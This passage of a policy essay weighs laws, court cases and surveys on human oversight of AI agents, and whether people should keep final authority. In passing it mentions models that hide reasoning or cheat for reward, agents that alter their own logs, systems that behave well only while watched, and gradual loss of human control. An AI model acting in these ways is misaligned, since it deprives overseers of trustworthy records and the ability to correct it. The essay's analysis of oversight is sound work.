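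Lawmakers are loosening these rules in places. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions that have significant effects and don't use sensitive data. No human has to take part in making these decisions, but the people affected must be able to learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene afterwards.

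### Human judgment over force

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons' designers to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate it. In 2018 the US government told a United Nations meeting that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

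Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military uses them. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

The directive guarantees less human control than Article 14 does, although many people think it guarantees that control. It is department policy, so the Secretary of Defense could weaken it further without a vote in Congress, although he has to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. The contract terms that OpenAI published in February 2026 for its work with the department still cited the 2023 version.

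### Who takes the blame

When a supervised machine causes harm, the supervisor is an obvious person to blame, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

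One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although they had acted on misleading information.

The aftermath of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe largely fits the pattern. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had left emergency braking entirely to the car's operator. The operator, whose inattention made her partly responsible, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

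The shop employee who approves 300 refunds an hour is in a similar position. If she wrongly approves a $5,000 refund, the log will record her name but not that her manager gave her 12 seconds to read each case.

A Florida jury divided the blame differently in August 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

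The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

If nobody had been responsible for supervising the car, Tesla might have had to pay all $129 million in compensation. Sharing the fault with McGee reduced its part by two-thirds, which would give any manufacturer a reason to keep describing its product as supervised. But punitive damages brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly twice the entire compensation. If higher courts uphold such awards, selling a system to customers who predictably stop watching could cost more than taking responsibility for the driving. One jury's verdict doesn't establish that, and other juries have sided with Tesla.

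### When a company takes over the duty

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps someone responsible for a self-driving car without requiring anyone to watch the road. Before the government authorises one, a company must agree to be its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how the car drives. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person watching it, ready to step in immediately.

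While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. They must still be fit to drive, and they must take over if the car signals them to. If they don't, their immunity ends after a set period. Some authorised cars won't need anyone in the driver's seat, but a licensed operator must then oversee the journey and deal with problems. The responsible company faces fines and can lose its authorisation, and its managers may commit a crime if they give false safety information. A person injured in a crash claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

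The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk. A company can meet this standard, whereas Article 14 gives no level of performance at which oversight may stop. The government has been planning to bring the Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

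Software agents have no equivalent authorisation scheme, but a business can already be liable for what its software tells customers. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this, and it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

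### What companies forbid

Many companies have their own rules about what agents may decide. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, cites a survey of technology-sector leaders released by the consulting firm KPMG in October 2026. The share whose companies had identified high-risk uses where AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter.

In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026), about two-thirds of technology leaders already reported such bans, so the 67% looks like a return to the earlier level. The *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026) covered 100 leaders at large American companies, and in samples of that size a difference of 45 percentage points is far too large to be chance. But it is hard to believe that most of these companies dropped their bans in the spring and restored them in the summer.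 KPMG may have changed the question or the way it counted the answers.

Across all industries, the increase was small, from 43% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) to the 49% KPMG reported for the third quarter. If both surveys covered about 200 people, as the one in between did, the six-point difference could easily be chance. Banks were already at 67% in the first quarter, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026* (2026), perhaps because they have more regulators to satisfy.

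These percentages also don't show how much work the bans cover. A company that bans its agents only from dismissing employees counts the same as one that bans them from almost everything.

Law seems to influence when people step in. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), the most common reason for overriding an AI system's output was a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements (47%), followed by low confidence or quality scores (43%). Of the leaders surveyed, 52% planned to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action, but human oversight skills were a challenge for 43% of leaders overall and 67% of those in technology.

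By the third quarter, 73% of leaders told KPMG they were confident they could manage AI risks at scale. The same month, EY (2026) found that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of autonomous systems. Both firms sell advice on managing AI, so neither is neutral. Leaders' confidence is also a poor measure of whether anyone would notice a bad decision.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

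Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies, that a legal requirement for oversight can do harm. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Because the policies rely on people being able to do this, a government can defend a faulty or unjust system by pointing to the human who supposedly checks it. Without that defence, the government might have had to fix or abandon the system. The official who signs the decisions also gets the blame.

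Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Under such a rule, Utah would have had to publish evidence that doctors catch the prescription agent's errors before relying on them to do so.

The opinion post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* makes the related complaint that the Act relies on human oversight when there is no evidence that it works. That goes too far, since Waymo's trained operators seem to have prevented more than half of their cars' potential collisions. Oversight can work when a company selects and trains people for it, but a law that only requires a person to be present doesn't make a company do that.

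One reply to Green is that lawmakers could improve the rules instead of abandoning them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. For example, several people could decide together, serve for limited periods and have to justify their decisions to others. The World Economic Forum article recommends rules that test whether a reviewer can really override the system. These proposals are largely compatible with Green's position, since he objects to oversight without evidence that it works and would accept a form that had passed a test.

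Crootof, Kaminski and Price's list suggests another reply, which is that a person who rarely catches errors may still be useful to someone who wants an explanation or a chance to object. This is a good reason to keep people for appeals, but a much weaker reason to have them approve every decision, because an applicant gets no explanation or chance to object from an approver she never meets.

Green's proposal could also leave agencies free to use the same algorithms with no check at all, if lawmakers abolished ineffective oversight but never created the public review. His objection is strongest against new systems that a government can still decline to use. Where an agency already depends on an algorithm, a poor reviewer may be better than none until the agency sets up proper oversight, provided nobody cites the reviewer as proof that the system is safe.

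### Delay, permission or a nominal supervisor

How much a law limits autonomy depends largely on what a company must prove before it can remove the person. In Britain, a carmaker will have to prove that its car drives safely enough, so it can get permission by improving its technology. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a bank whose agent decides on loans will need human overseers from December 2027 however good the agent is, even if they make its decisions worse by overruling it. This requirement could delay full autonomy indefinitely, but only for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and the agent could still decide most loans without anyone's approval.

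Supervision is most likely to become nominal where the law requires a human reviewer but nobody tests her work. The bank can't remove her, and to make her effective it would have to plant errors for her to catch, reduce her caseload and give her practice without the agent. Leaving her in place and letting the agent do the work would be cheaper. The GDPR's requirement of meaningful involvement should prevent this, but a regulator would have to investigate how she reaches her decisions. If she rarely disagreed with the agent, that wouldn't prove neglect, because the agent might be right. Liability rules add to the temptation to keep her as a formality if her presence reduces what the bank or its software supplier has to pay.

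Most agents fall outside these rules. No law requires the shop to have anyone approve a $40 refund, and the shop bears the loss from a wrong one whether or not an employee approved it, so it gains little from an approver who doesn't catch mistakes. Legal requirements account for only a small part of today's supervision of agents, but in lending and hiring they could become the main reason it continues once agents are more reliable than the people who check them.

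## Whether people should keep final authority for good

Legislators can require a human overseer indefinitely, even if the overseer doesn't improve the decisions. Whether they should depends partly on what the overseer is supposed to do. Final authority is the power to set an agent's rules, overrule it and switch it off. A bank can keep that power while its agent decides every loan application without human approval, so someone can defend final authority and still think routine approval is a waste of time.

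### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues took a firm position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a year before Mitchell and Ghosh wrote about how oversight wears people out. The paper ranks systems on five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

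They then used product descriptions, surveys and earlier research to judge how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the more control people give up, the more risks they face. At the first four levels, a developer controls which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block.

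Their main historical example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The case shows how valuable a person can be when a machine is badly wrong and there is time to check. But software could also compare the warning systems.

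Mitchell and colleagues say they found "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. This claim is stronger than their analysis supports, because they also list possible gains from greater autonomy, including efficiency and help for disabled people. They don't measure any of the risks or benefits, so they can't show that the risks always outweigh the benefits.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous AI system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against full autonomy and refuse to put a time limit on their position, because some of the arguments would hold however good AI became.

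Many of the 12 arguments could stop applying, though. One is that models hide their reasoning or cheat to get a reward, which better training might solve. Another is that reported AI incidents rose from under 100 to more than 600 after early 2023, but far more people had started using AI by then. Adewumi and colleagues also argue that AI needs oversight because it inherits human faults, such as prejudice and deception, that no generation has got rid of, but the people overseeing it have the same faults.

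Adewumi and colleagues have a more durable reply to people who call humans a bottleneck, because it would hold even if AI were perfect. They would keep human oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable, since removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of being useful. But this is an argument for giving people worthwhile work, and an oversight job that consists of approving 300 refunds an hour doesn't provide that.

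Neither paper rules out a refund agent that pays small claims with nobody watching, since such an agent doesn't write its own code or choose its own goals. Coding agents are a harder case because they routinely write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so whether they would object to Claude Code's auto mode would depend on whether an automated check counts as such a constraint.

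### Who may change the rules

According to the argument from legitimacy, the people a system affects should be able to change its rules, even if the system is safe and very good at its job. Suppose a city lets an agent allocate public housing, and the agent places families better than officials did by every measure the city tracks. Residents may still disagree about whether families with young children should go ahead of people who have waited longer. A more capable agent can predict the effects of each rule, but it can't settle which rule residents ought to want. If residents can't change the rule later, they have lost a say in how their city treats them.

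This argument requires residents to have power over the agent, but they don't need to approve each placement. Legislatures similarly let central banks set interest rates but can change the banks' mandates. Human control may not give residents that power. If only three executives at a software company could switch the agent off, humans would be in control, but the residents would have no more power than before.

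Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a version of this argument. He wrote in November 2026 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Anyone who takes that view has to say how much worse the decisions can be and still be acceptable, and few people would accept many extra deaths to keep a human dispatcher for ambulances.

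### When a veto does harm

The case for treating human authority as temporary starts from the fact that human review can make decisions worse. The experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled suggest that a useful reviewer can become a harmful one once the agent is better than the reviewer at the task. We can work out when this happens with a simple calculation.

Suppose the agent is wrong in a share *f* of cases. The reviewer blocks a share *c* of its bad decisions and, by mistake, a share *b* of its good ones. If a bad decision costs *L* and blocking a good one costs *K*, her veto helps only when:

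*f* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *f*) × *b* × *K*

Suppose a person with final authority over an agent blocks half of its bad decisions and 2% of its good ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, then in every 200 cases she blocks ten bad decisions and about four good ones. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she blocks one bad decision and still about four good ones. Her review does more harm than good once the agent's error rate falls below about 3.8%. If a bad decision does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked good one, her review remains useful until the agent is wrong only once in about 2,500 cases.

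High stakes justify keeping a veto for longer, but a reviewer who never improves will eventually do more harm than good if the agent keeps improving. This is a strong argument against vetoes on individual decisions, but a weaker one against authority over the rules. An owner who changes the refund policy twice a year has few chances to spoil a good decision, though a bad policy would affect every customer. The argument also assumes that people agree on what a bad decision is. They would agree about a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, but might not about a housing decision.

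### Losing authority without deciding to

People might also lose authority because those who keep a slow human check on AI fall behind those who don't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, companies that insist on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and countries that rely on people for defence or administration may lose ground to rivals. People then have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore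 them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is, so voting would have less effect.

Attempts to fix one part could weaken another. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process.

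The pressure depends on how much the human check slows growth. Suppose two shops start out equal, and one keeps a check that reduces its growth from 11% a year to 10%. After 25 years it still has 44% of their combined sales. If the rival grows at 15% instead, the first shop's share falls to 25%. A shop that reviews only its largest refunds probably loses much less than one percentage point of growth. A company that trades shares or defends networks against automated attacks may lose so much that it can't keep the check.

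This prediction doesn't show that people should give up authority. Kulveit and colleagues instead conclude that people should measure and protect their remaining influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the prediction. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Borrowing a historian's image, he says technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He expects AI to provoke political movements and counter-movements, and countries to take different paths.

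His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly describe how such efforts could fail. Earlier cases give some support to both sides. London's unions opposed driverless trains, but many programmers let their coding agents run commands without approval because approving them was a nuisance. People seem likely to defend a check that protects their jobs or lives, and to readily give up one they find tedious.

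Expecting a handover to AI may also help bring it about. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they all like it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed employee of a large AI company says that rule by AI isn't his preferred outcome but that he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. One employee and one executive don't establish what the industry thinks. But if the people who build AI systems consider a handover inevitable,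 they have little reason to design for anything else.

### What AI companies say

Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. The version published in January 2026 ties this priority to the current phase of AI development, because today's models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If people could one day check a model's values reliably, that reason would be much weaker. The constitution is therefore compatible with the stepping-stone view, unlike Adewumi and colleagues' position.

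OpenAI's leaders sound more absolute. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

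This differs from the approach of Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, who let an agent's capability grow but limit its permissions. Altman and Brockman want to limit capability too, which makes sense if people can't enforce limits on a system much smarter than they are. But they would let the limits rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit that can keep rising rules nothing out for good. Still, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each increase, which could slow them down if someone outside the companies judged the evidence.

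In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare the handover to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

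The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks, because regulators can count a car's crashes and take it off the road. A society that handed its government over to AI would have no agreed measure of success and might be unable to take it back.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguishes AI that governs, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He and his rivals all have a commercial interest, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

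The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn over life-critical and safety-critical cases to AI, which could still count as tasks under his own distinction between tasks and governing. But in a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for, which would be governing.

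The boundary is hard to hold even with good intentions, because an agent that completes enough tasks can end up making policy. If a refund agent handles every claim for a national retailer, its judgments about doubtful claims become the actual refund policy, regardless of the written one. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues more generally that each decision to delegate can be rational even though together they leave people with formal authority but not effective control.

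### The value of waiting

When people can't undo a handover, they may do better to wait, even if the handover looks like a good bet. Suppose a government is deciding whether to give an AI system permanent authority over a public service, and the system has a 90% chance of being good. Compared with keeping people in charge, a good system would make people better off by two units a year over the next 50 years, while a bad one would make them worse off by ten units a year.

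A good handover is worth 100 units in total, and a bad one costs 500. On average, handing over now is worth:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

If the government waits five years, only 45 years remain, so a good handover is worth 90 and a bad one costs 450. But suppose that by then, tests will show for certain whether the system is good. The government will hand over only if it is, and waiting is worth:

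0.9 × 90 = 81

Waiting is twice as good, although it gives up five years of benefits in the likely case that the system was fine all along. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Hand over now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a bad handover, and waiting reveals whether the system is bad | 40 | 81 |
| Nobody can undo a bad handover, and waiting reveals nothing | 40 | 36 |
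| The government can undo a bad handover after one year, and waiting reveals whether the system is bad | 89 | 81 |

Whether to delay a handover that can't be undone depends mainly on how much people learn while they wait. If tests never reject a good system and catch a share *d* of bad ones, waiting is worth 36 + 45*d*. That is better than handing over now if the tests would catch more than about 9% of bad systems. Five years of supervised use might not achieve even that low rate if a bad system behaves well only while people are watching.

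The decision also depends on how sure the government is of the system at the start. If it is more than 98% sure, it should hand over authority at once, even if waiting would remove all doubt. If it could never become more than 83% sure, it should never hand over authority, because the expected loss would always outweigh the expected gain. The example can therefore support permanent human authority only if the doubt is permanent, and otherwise it supports a delay.

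Competition can also make handing over authority now the better choice. Suppose a rival might hand over first and leave the country 100 units worse off. If the chance of this exceeded about 23%, waiting would be worse than handing over now. If a government and its rival each believe they are in a race, both might accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse.

Some real delays are much smaller. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on what the company can learn in that time.

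All of this assumes that self-government has no value beyond its results. Someone who would rather live under imperfect rules that people can change should count losing the power to change them as a harm, even when the system is good. In the example, a loss of two units a year would cancel the whole benefit.

### Rules, audits and an off-switch

A middle position is to let agents act alone while people keep the power to set the rules, audit the results and take the work back. This avoids most of the harm that vetoes do and takes less of people's time than routine approval. Because people can take the work back, they also have less reason to delay handing it over. But the arrangement works only if people can use their power in practice, which a contract or law granting it doesn't ensure.

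Someone has to be able to do the work when the agent is off. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop that once had ten clerks, each handling 100 a day. If the shop keeps two clerks and they stay in practice, it pays a fifth of the old wages, and on the day it switches the agent off, they can handle the 200 most urgent refunds while 800 customers wait. If it keeps none, the owner can still switch the agent off, but then nobody gets a refund. California could suspend Cruise's driverless-car permits without stranding San Francisco because people still knew how to drive. A second agent from another company could also take over the work, unless it had the same fault.

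The auditors need information from sources other than the agent. Since agents may alter their own logs, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, the shop can compare payments with its bank statements and call a random sample of customers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may have to rely on other AI systems to review more complicated work. That might be acceptable if people can test the reviewers with planted errors, but the quality of the audit would depend on how good those tests are.

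People must also be willing to use their power. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings has a reason to ignore an unfavorable audit, and the customers who lose money can't switch the agent off. The argument from legitimacy supports giving some of the power to those customers or to someone who represents them, such as a regulator who can suspend the agent, because the middle position otherwise protects only the owner's authority.

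Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A more direct test would be for a shop owner to switch off her AI agent for a day without warning. If the shop gets through the day, she still has real authority, but if she is afraid to try, she has probably already lost it.

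Competition threatens these fallback arrangements before it threatens the formal right to switch an agent off. Two spare clerks look like waste in any year when nothing goes wrong, and a shop that dismisses them can charge a little less. A country could remove that advantage within its borders by requiring every shop to keep a working fallback, much as the EU's oversight duties will apply to all banks that lend there. Governments would have to agree on such a rule to remove the advantage between countries, and check that the others were following it. Altman and Brockman say every leading AI company should be willing to put human control first, but a company that does so while its competitors don't still bears a cost that they avoid.
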